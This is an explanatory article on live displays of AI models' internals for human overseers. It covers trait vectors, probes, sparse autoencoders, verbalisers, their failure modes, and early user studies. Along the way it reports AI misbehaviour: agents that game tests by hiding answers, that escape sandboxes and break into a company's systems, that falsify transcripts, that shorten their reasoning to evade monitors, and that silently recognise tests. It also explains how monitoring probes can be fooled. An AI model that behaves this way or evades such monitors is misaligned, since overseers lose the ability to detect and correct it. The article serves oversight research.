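# Operator interfaces that show a model's internals for real-time oversight

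## What does it mean to show an overseer a model's internals?

An operator interface for a model's internals is a screen that shows the person supervising an AI system some of the system's intermediate computations while it is running. Some of these interfaces also let the person change the computations. "Internals" means the numbers inside a neural network and the structures that researchers find in them. Most supervision of AI still consists of people, or software acting for them, reading what a system writes and checking what it does.

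Suppose an engineer is supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes files and runs commands on its own, as it tries to make a company's payment software pass its tests. Half of the screen shows the agent's text and commands. The agent writes that it is moving some logic into a helper module, and the commands fit that description. The other half shows a bar labelled "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a task without doing the work. The bar is computed from the model's internals, and it climbs from near zero to the top of its scale. The helper module contains the answers that the tests check for.

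The scene is invented, but its parts exist. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Probes are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra often framed this kind of workaround as normal code modularisation, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint.

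### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, using the lists for earlier tokens. The list a layer holds for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and begins again. Activations therefore change with every token. The model's parameters, or weights, are set in training and stay the same throughout a conversation, so a live display has little to show from them.

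The first difficulty is the quantity of numbers. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer produces 640,000 numbers for a single token, and 640 million for a thousand-token answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call such activations "opaque to a human reader". Every display therefore has to translate activations into something readable, such as a score from a probe or a sentence from a second model. The overseer sees the translation and has to take its accuracy largely on trust.

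Reading a model's internals is worth the effort because it can provide information that the text lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the activations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although nothing it had written said so. An evaluator who reads only the transcript would take the good behaviour in such a case at face value.

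### The overseer's task

An overseer is the person responsible for noticing that a system is going wrong, diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do and acting. In real-time oversight, these four steps together must take less time than the system takes to get from the first detectable sign of trouble to the damage.

That interval can be very short, as when an agent deletes a database with one command, but it can also be surprisingly long. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that monitoring the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring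 was not running at the time. If it had been, the team could have spent hours on diagnosis and still stopped the agents.

A model writes faster than a person can read, and one overseer may be responsible for many agents, so the overseer will usually miss a bar that jumps for a second and drops again. The display therefore has to hold the peak or mark the change. Often software monitors the readings and alerts a person only when a value crosses a threshold. In that case, the software handles the first step, noticing, and the person's work starts at the second.

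Diagnosis is harder to do quickly. A deception score might rise because the agent is deceiving its user, or because it is writing a story about a swindler or summarising someone else's phishing email. To tell these apart, the overseer needs the exact passage where the score rose, the surrounding text, and some idea of how often the score is wrong. The agent keeps working during the diagnosis unless the interface can pause it.

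The decision requires weighing the harm of halting a sound job against the harm of letting a bad one run. An overseer who has to work out that trade-off after the bar has gone up, or find someone with the authority to make it, will often be too late. Finally, the action has to take effect before the next irreversible step. The overseer may stop the agent, cut off its access, send it a correction, or steer it by altering its activations while it runs. OpenAI's monitoring of its own use of GPT-6 Astra pages people who can stop the workload. In such a system, a better display could help people notice a problem sooner, but it would not change the outcome if the stop command still arrived after the damage.

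### Users, overseers and auditors

An end user, a professional overseer and an auditor would want quite different things from the same activations.

The end user is talking to a chatbot and has a stake in the answer. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that lay users mostly want signals of the model's confidence and context, so they know how far to trust it, and care less about how the network works. These users can rephrase a question or close the window, but they aren't responsible for protecting anyone else's system.

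A professional overseer is on duty, is responsible for runs that someone else started, and has the authority to stop them, but may see nothing alarming for weeks. The engineer with the payment software is one example.

An auditor works after the event and can rerun a transcript, try a second method and discard a false lead, which an overseer on duty has little time to do. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute published its report on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which investigates what the behaviour reveals about the model, came out eleven weeks later.

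Software also does part of the auditing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 by Anthropic in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score for awareness of being tested was 6 or higher, the level at which the internal readings connect that awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

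Auditors do need access to the model, though. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers could not either. As far as Henry could find in the published reports, no one had read the model's activations during the incident. The investigators therefore had to rely largely on what the agents had written.

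### The dashboard proposal

The idea of a live display for people outside the laboratory goes back to an essay about chatbots, *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). Viégas and Wattenberg observe that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, while a far more complicated language model gives its user only text. They propose a dashboard beside the conversation that shows the system's internal state in real time.

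Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that neural networks contain, at least in part, interpretable models of the things they deal with, and that these internal models are natural material for an interface. They single out two that should matter in almost any application. The "User Model" is the network's representation of the person it is talking to. They point out that ChatGPT, writing in Portuguese, had to choose a grammatical gender for its user, and switched from masculine to feminine when the user mentioned wearing a dress. A user writing in English would not have seen the switch. The "System Model" is the network's representation of itself, including whether it is producing fact or fiction. In their mock-up, an orange highlight marks a sudden change between fact and fiction.

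Viégas and Wattenberg point out that people read one another's faces as well as listening to the words, in response to the objection that language can already express anything a user needs to know. They add that a system may hold information it "cannot or will not express". They also defend displaying imperfect internal models. Cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes flicker between lanes at a stop light, which usefully reminds the driver that the sensors make mistakes.

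They called the argument "tentative and untested" and had run no user studies. The comparison with a car also has a weakness that matters for oversight. A speedometer measures one well-defined quantity in known units, and drivers know to slow down when the number is too high. A gauge for deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) has no agreed unit, and the right response to a high value depends on what caused it. Of the four steps, the car dashboard helps with noticing because diagnosis is trivial, whereas with a language model diagnosis may take most of the effort.

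In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) expanded the proposal, listing monitoring, warnings about problematic internal states and steering as uses for a dashboard. They compared it to the artificial horizon and altimeter, which made aircraft safer and easier to control. They also suggested that shared measures could lead to shared limits, as speedometers go with speed limits. The dashboard was still meant mainly for the user in the conversation. In a December 2024 talk, *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas argued that interpretability can make networks safer only if lay users as well as experts have access to it.

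### What existing tools offer

Huang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, sort the tools built so far along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it describes | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the person does with the internals | Inspect, steer, edit |
| Target | Which part of the network the tool reaches | Activations, components, circuits, parameters |
| Referent | What researchers take that part to represent | Concepts, computations, information about the user, behaviour |
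| Purpose | What the person wants from it | Understanding the mechanism, making sense of a subject, decision support, auditing, control |

Inspecting a network does not change it. Steering changes behaviour by degrees, depending on how strongly it alters a representation, while editing makes a targeted change or removes something. Components are architectural units of the network, and a circuit is the smallest part that carries out a given behaviour. The engineer's bar would count as inspection, for decision support, of activations that represent a behaviour.

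Huang and colleagues place eleven interfaces in this scheme. Eight of them work on activations, and seven let the user change something as well as look. Only three are for lay users, and all three are chatbot dashboards. The rest let researchers and auditors explore features, circuits and raw connections. The eleven are examples rather than a complete list, so the proportion only roughly indicates where the effort has gone.

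The scheme also leaves out professional overseers. Huang and colleagues discuss interfaces for "everyday users" and for "auditors and safety researchers", but a person whose job is to monitor an agent as it runs belongs to neither group. That person needs to be as careful as an auditor while working almost as fast as a user. The scheme's options also don't include stopping the agent, the overseer's simplest remedy, because doing so doesn't act on the internals.

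### Why written reasoning may reveal less

Interest in reading models' internals has grown because the main alternative, reading the chain of thought, shows signs of becoming less reliable. Overseers of reasoning models have relied heavily on the chain of thought, where models often write explicitly what they are about to do. This works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters.

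OpenAI tested this for GPT-6 Astra by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. The monitor was given only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. When given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, more often left them empty or nearly so, and often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, except in tests involving destructive actions and in one set of health questions, where Astra's written reasoning made an answer look independent when a planted opinion had influenced it.

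OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. When told that a monitor was present, Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade monitors with access only to that reasoning.

Anthropic has reported something similar. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 does far better than earlier Claude models on problems it must solve without writing its reasoning in the chain of thought. Lindsey concludes that monitoring activations has become more urgent.

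These findings concern what models can leave unwritten. They are not evidence that models hide misconduct in ordinary use. OpenAI's results on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and the company says it is investigating alternatives that include activation monitoring. A shorter chain of thought is not evidence that activations will supply the information the text has lost.

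### The case for text and actions

Some of the same evidence supports the view that overseers can do without internals. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor that sees only actions to detect. Astra's actions were easier to judge than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily when the test called for hiding them. According to OpenAI, a monitor reading plain text would have been enough in the July break-in, but nobody had switched it on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, makes a similar but more general recommendation to start with the simplest methods and add complexity only once they have failed. Its simple methods include probing and steering as well as reading the chain of thought, so the advice does not exclude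 internals.

The view is weakest for subtle misconduct. If a model deliberately underperforms on a piece of safety research, its actions look the same as those of a model that isn't good enough. An agent can also tamper with text. METR found that agents in the July incident had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Viégas and Wattenberg argued in 2023 that a readout of internal state gives people information the system itself may not easily be able to use, but they conceded that a system might learn to fool the readout.

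In a fair test, two groups of overseers would see the same agent, text and record of actions, and one group would also see a live reading of the agent's activations. The reading helps if that group catches more misbehaviour and corrects more of it in time, without mistakenly stopping more runs in which the agent behaves properly. A probe's accuracy on a benchmark isn't enough to show this, because a person may overlook or misunderstand an accurate reading. A good benchmark result also wouldn't show that anyone needs a display, because software could act on the same reading without a person watching.

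## How are a model's activations turned into readings a person can use?

The bar on the engineer's screen shows a single number, which software computes from an activation made up of thousands of numbers. One of the simplest ways to do this uses a trait vector, a direction in the space of the model's activations that tracks a trait such as sycophancy or toxicity. Just as three numbers mark a point in ordinary space, an activation of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A point further along the trait vector should indicate more of the trait.

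### Building a trait vector

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn used trait vectors in *Neural Transparency* (2025) to show people what sort of chatbot their instructions would produce. Their later system, described in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), updates the scores during the conversation. Both systems run on small open-weight Llama models, because the method needs direct access to the activations.

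The researchers started with pairs of opposite system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. For empathy, one prompt in the 2025 system called for "deep understanding" and compassion, and its partner called for detachment and a focus on facts. For each trait, a language model wrote five such pairs and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, such as how to support a close friend who just lost a job. The chatbot answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 replies per trait. Another model graded the replies, and the researchers dropped those that didn't show the trait or its opposite as instructed.

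At a given layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, then averaged the results separately for replies that showed the trait and replies that showed its opposite. They subtracted the opposite group's average from the trait group's average to get the trait vector. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions.

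If activations had only three numbers, the average for sycophantic replies might be (3, 1, 2) and the average for honest ones (1, 1, 0). The trait vector would then be v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2). To score a new activation a, the software projects it onto v:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The dot product a · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The term ‖v‖² is the squared length of v, here 2² + 0² + 2² = 8. For a = (1, 4, 2), the dot product is 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75, meaning the part of a that lies along v is 0.75 times as long as v. Measuring in multiples of v makes scores for different traits easier to compare, since some trait vectors are much longer than others.

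The 4 in the middle of a could be 400 and the score would still be 0.75, because the two groups of replies did not differ in that position. More generally, the part of an activation at right angles to v has no effect on the score, and that part usually makes up most of a real activation. A low sycophancy score is therefore no evidence that nothing else is wrong.

By the same formula, the average honest reply scores 2/8 = 0.25 and the average sycophantic reply scores 10/8 = 1.25, so a score of 0.75 is halfway between them. Readers could also easily mistake it for three-quarters of the way from honest to sycophantic. The two averages are always 1 apart, but their positions on the scale depend on what the two groups have in common, so a raw score means little without reference points.

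### From a score to a bar

Karny and colleagues in 2025 got reference points by having a language model write system prompts that expressed each trait, and its opposite, as strongly as possible. They divided positive scores by the highest score these prompts produced, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. The 2026 system takes its extremes from simulated conversations, with the messages shuffled so that their position does not distort the range. Both displays then split each trait into two labels. For example, a score of −0.3 for empathy appears as 0.3 on "unempathetic" and 0 on "empathetic".

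A half-full toxicity bar thus means roughly half the strongest toxic reading the researchers could provoke, not a 50% chance of a toxic reply. The label also depends on where the cutoff is set. The 2025 method sets it at a raw score of zero, so in the three-number example the display would label the average honest reply, which scores 0.25, as slightly sycophantic.

The researchers also had to choose which layer of the network to read. They used the one whose scores best matched the level of the trait requested in the prompt. This was layer 20 of 26 in the 2025 model and layer 11 in the 2026 model.

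They chose the last token of the prompt, just before the chatbot starts its reply. The activation at that point can reflect the whole conversation so far. The model also has to process this token before it can produce the first word of its answer, so the score is available before the reply, and the display can change before the user has read anything alarming. However, this score describes only the model's state at the start of its reply. A coding agent may work for an hour after a single instruction, and its overseer would need new readings throughout.

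Wording can shift a score even when the meaning stays the same. In the 2025 system, shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with equivalent content, and the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

### Testing the scores

For both systems, the researchers tested the scores with system prompts that called for a trait at a set level, such as empathy at 3 out of 10, and checked whether the scores rose with the level. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight-line relationship with the level explains. R² is 1 if the points lie exactly on a line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation.

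In 2025, R² ranged from 0.34 for hallucination to 0.90 for the best trait, with sycophancy at about 0.56. In 2026 it was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Part of the improvement may come from leaving hallucination out of the later set, but sycophancy, which is in both sets, also improved. Karny and colleagues attribute the poor result for hallucination to the difficulty of eliciting it consistently. The same difficulty is likely to arise with other complex behaviour that an overseer would want to catch.

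Both studies compared scores with the trait level requested in a prompt, not with the model's behavior. A chatbot told to be highly toxic may refuse, but its score could still be high because the instructions are about toxicity. In 2026, three people rated a sample of 60 prompts on a ten-point scale, and their ratings were on average within about one point of the intended level. This supports using the prompts as a standard, but it does not test the model's replies.

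In a 2026 check, Karny and colleagues used simulated user messages designed to push each trait up or down. With an ordinary assistant, the messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but those meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the chatbot hardly became more sycophantic or the score hardly reflected the change, and only a comparison with the chatbot's replies could show which.

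### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. To build one for reward hacking, researchers would record activations from runs with and without it, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction, as a trait vector does, but training finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples, while a trait vector is the difference between two averages.

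A text has many tokens, so the designers must also decide how to combine their scores. An average works for short texts but hides a brief high-scoring passage in a long one. If ten tokens score 1 and 10,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short prompts did not generalize to long ones. The researchers got better results when they based a text's score on its highest-scoring tokens or its highest-scoring short stretch.

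Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced errors further. Google now uses probes informed by this work in Gemini. These probes examine users' requests, so their success is evidence about detecting misuse by people rather than misconduct by the model.

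Probes typically err by responding to something that was only correlated with the label in training. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, describes tests of existing deception probes on harmless text. The probes often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, acting out a deceptive line, or translating one. An overseer using such a probe still has to judge whether the model is really being deceptive, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis.

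### Features from sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its designers labeled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each position in the list has its own direction, called a feature, and the activation is approximately the sum of the few active features. Many features match something a person can name. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a feature for numbers ending in 91 when they traced how Claude Opus 4.6 answered an arithmetic question.

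Once the sparse autoencoder is trained, a person or a language model looks through the passages in which each feature is most active and writes a label for it. A display can then list the active features by label and strength. Training requires a large collection of activations, but running the trained autoencoder is a simple calculation, so it could keep up with a model in use.

Errors tend to come from the labels and from gaps in coverage. A label may be too broad, or may fit only the passages its author read. Some concepts have no feature of their own, so a model may be deceptive even when no deception feature is active.

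Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team was mostly wrong to expect that probes built from features, being interpretable, would hold up better on new kinds of data. The team also struggled to interpret its main measure of progress, how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt activations, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. Verbalisers have a similar problem.

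### Verbalisers

A verbaliser turns an activation into sentences instead of scores. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, consist of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from this text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction AR(z), where z is the text.

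The researchers measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Their natural language autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable because both modules first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Without this stage, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. To check whether the two modules had developed a private code, they tried paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. Each change made reconstruction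 only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The verbaliser's text sometimes suggests that a model suspects a test when the model's own writing does not. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being retired. It declined, and in one transcript its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but the verbaliser's text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such suspicion, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the verbaliser's explanation of any of them referred to a test. The rate was 4% in real coding sessions and above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

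Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should raise or lower its suspicion, such as by making the test prompts more realistic. The readings generally moved in the expected direction, but they are not calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model puts the chance of a test at 20%. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the verbaliser detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from several thousand rarely included the relevant passage. An overseer who sampled a long run this way could also miss a brief warning.

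Verbalisers' explanations can also contain invented details. One explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the four natural language autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For a sentence giving Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell.

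Despite those figures, the explanations still have some value, since a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim would presumably also count as unsupported if it correctly described something that the model represented but the text did not contain. However, more training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and Lek and colleagues, who retrained the method on three open models, found that it rose as reconstruction improved.

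Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the objective itself is the problem, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. An experiment in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. It used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The right explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent alternatives that differed in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

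The experiment covered one released model and 35 of these close comparisons. It also treated the verbaliser's original text as true, so some of the "true" claims may have been false, which would make the tool look worse than it is. Still, an overseer who reads one alarming sentence on a display has to make this kind of judgement, and can't see the original activation in any form they could compare with the sentence.

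Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a judge model that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. They used it only briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the text vague and hedged. They also found, using the small model Qwen3-8B, that verbalisers can reveal information that a model fails to report when asked, such as the native language of an essay's author. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the native language much more accurately from the essays alone, which leaves a verbaliser less to add.

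The computation required may be the biggest obstacle to live use. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens to explain the activation at a single token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average takes less computation. Bazzani and Mossing found that this made it easier to detect that a model was fabricating facts, because the signal ran through the whole fabricated passage, but harder to recover a secret word that a model had been trained to conceal, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply. A live display could also run a probe that needs little computation on every token and call the verbaliser only where the probe's score jumps, but it would miss whatever the probe missed.

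### How readings mislead

A reading may track something that usually accompanies a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight lie-detection and truth probes on cases that broke such links. One test asked for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". A probe that tracked obedience rather than truth would favour "[11]". Other tests separated truth from what the model was likely to write next, and from the beliefs of a character it was playing. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed every test after training on simple facts that included correct answers that broke instructions, so better training data can fix at least some of these faults.

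A reading can also track a behaviour closely without reflecting its cause. To test for a cause, researchers change the activation along the measured direction and see whether the behaviour changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares real trait vectors with random directions and with vectors built from the same replies with shuffled labels. The real vectors changed the trait three to ten times as much as these controls. A reading that fails such a test may still give useful warnings, but an overseer shouldn't expect to correct the behaviour by changing the activation along that direction.

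New kinds of input cause further failures. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a probe to decide which of a model's replies needed an expensive check. When the probe's training data came from a different source than the replies, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. The activations may still contain the information a probe needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a probe trained on role-played deception in new situations such as insider trading. When restricted to between 8 and 15 well-chosen components of the activations, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new situations. But choosing those components took labelled examples from the new situations, which an overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of misconduct would not have.

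Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that developers should match probes to specific kinds of deception instead of looking for a universal detector. In their experiments, the choice of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. An operator who sees a bar labelled only "deception" may therefore assume that the probe detects more kinds of deception than it does.

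A label that was right at the start of a conversation can also become wrong. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the direction flipped, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They then trained a version that withstood this trick, but it still flipped in conversations about chakras or the model's consciousness when the questions were on those topics. It remained roughly correct for basic science questions, so an overseer who tested the display only with general-knowledge questions would have missed the problem.

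Training a model to keep a reading low can make the reading unreliable, because the model may learn to lower the reading while still showing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

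## Have live displays of a chatbot's internals been tested on people?

Researchers have tested live displays of a chatbot's internals on people at least twice, with 19 participants in 2024 and 246 in 2026. A study between those two, with 80 participants, showed people a chart of a chatbot's traits before they talked to it. The participants were students, researchers and members of the public chatting with fairly small open-weight models, and none had the job of overseeing the model. These studies are still the closest anyone has come to testing the dashboard proposal directly.

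### TalkTuner

The first study grew out of Viégas and Wattenberg's 2023 essay, and both worked on it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel beside the conversation that shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. This is a narrower version of the essay's "User Model", limited to four attributes that the researchers chose because they influence decisions such as hiring, lending and college admission.

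The chatbot ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained a linear probe for each category of each attribute, such as "adolescent" or "older adult" for age. The training data were 13,900 conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's latest message and runs the probes on the activation at the sentence's last token. On conversations held back from training, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers had planned a non-binary category for gender but dropped it, partly because gender identity was confused with sexual orientation in the generated conversations.

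At the start of a conversation, the panel shows "unknown" for all four attributes. As the user writes, it shows the most likely category for each, with a percentage for the model's confidence. In the full version, the user can also override a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

Eleven women and eight men took part, and each was paid $30. Sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and all had used chatbots before, so they were not typical users. They asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the panel as a display only, and one with the panel and its controls. The researchers varied which task went with which version. Participants thought aloud as they worked and gave an interview at the end.

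The readings were much less accurate in these conversations than in the earlier tests. After six turns, they matched participants' own reports of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. One woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, and the panel then classified her as a man with little schooling. It classified another woman as a man after she mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues caution that the gap between men and women may not be statistically significant with so few participants.

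When the panel was wrong about a user, it could still correctly show what the model was doing. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this. An overseer would need the panel to be accurate about the model, which the 78% figure doesn't measure.

Nearly half of the participants found biased responses, many of them by changing one of the chatbot's guesses about them and comparing the answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day itinerary. The researchers had not expected that kind of bias. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

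This is the closest any of the three studies came to showing people catching misbehaviour with the help of a model's internals, but it still falls well short. Chen and colleagues did not count the biased answers that participants missed, or check whether the ones participants found were more than chance differences between two replies. They also had no group looking for bias without the panel. Someone using an ordinary chatbot could make a similar comparison by asking the same question twice and claiming to be a man the second time, although the panel probably gave participants the idea.

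Trust went up for some participants and down for others. Ten of the 19 linked their trust to whether the model's guesses about them were correct. A chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still recommend a bad exercise plan, though judging it by those guesses is reasonable for a question about clothes. Finding stereotypes often lowered trust. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it".

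Seven participants were concerned about privacy, and three of them worried that companies would use the model's guesses about users for targeted advertising. Five were uncomfortable seeing a machine's inferences about who they were. This discomfort did not necessarily make people want the panel removed. One participant said that if the model was going to make guesses about her anyway, she would rather see them and be able to correct them.

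In a questionnaire, participants were more willing to use the full version again than the ordinary chatbot, and they rated their wish to see the model's guesses at 6.11 out of 7. They filled it in after using the ordinary chatbot and the full version, but not after the display-only version, so their answers can't be used to separate the value of seeing the guesses from the value of changing them. Chen and colleagues describe TalkTuner as a "design probe", a working prototype for drawing out reactions and ideas, and the study is best read that way.

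### A chart of traits before the conversation

In their 2025 study, Karny and colleagues displayed the chatbot's own traits instead of its guesses about the user. They recruited 80 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant wrote a system prompt for a companion chatbot that could offer emotional support, then predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the prompt would bring out each of eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity.

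After making these predictions, 42 participants saw a chart of the trait scores for their prompt. The other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite the prompt at any time. Participants in the chart group who rewrote it had to generate a new chart before continuing.

The chart is a "sunburst", a circle with a wedge for each trait label, and wedges with higher scores extend further out. Desirable traits are in a green sector, harmful ones in a red sector and neutral ones in a grey sector. The researchers preferred a circle to a bar chart because people pay more attention to whatever is at the top of a list. They also expected users to take in the outline at a glance. The scores came from the system prompt alone, so the chart did not change during the conversation.

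Participants misjudged how strongly their chatbots showed 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The researchers left out a sixteenth, "toxic", because its score never rose above zero. On average, people expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Their largest error was to greatly underestimate seriousness. Their predictions still correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, so a participant who expected more empathy than others did usually had a chatbot with a higher empathy score.

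Errors in level are hard to interpret here because a participant who answers 8 out of 10 for honesty is using a personal scale. There is no particular reason to expect it to match a scale based on the researchers' most extreme prompts. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings to the scores' scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

The study also didn't measure whether the chart made anyone more accurate. Participants made their predictions before the chart appeared and never repeated them, so the 11 misjudged traits reflect how people do without a chart.

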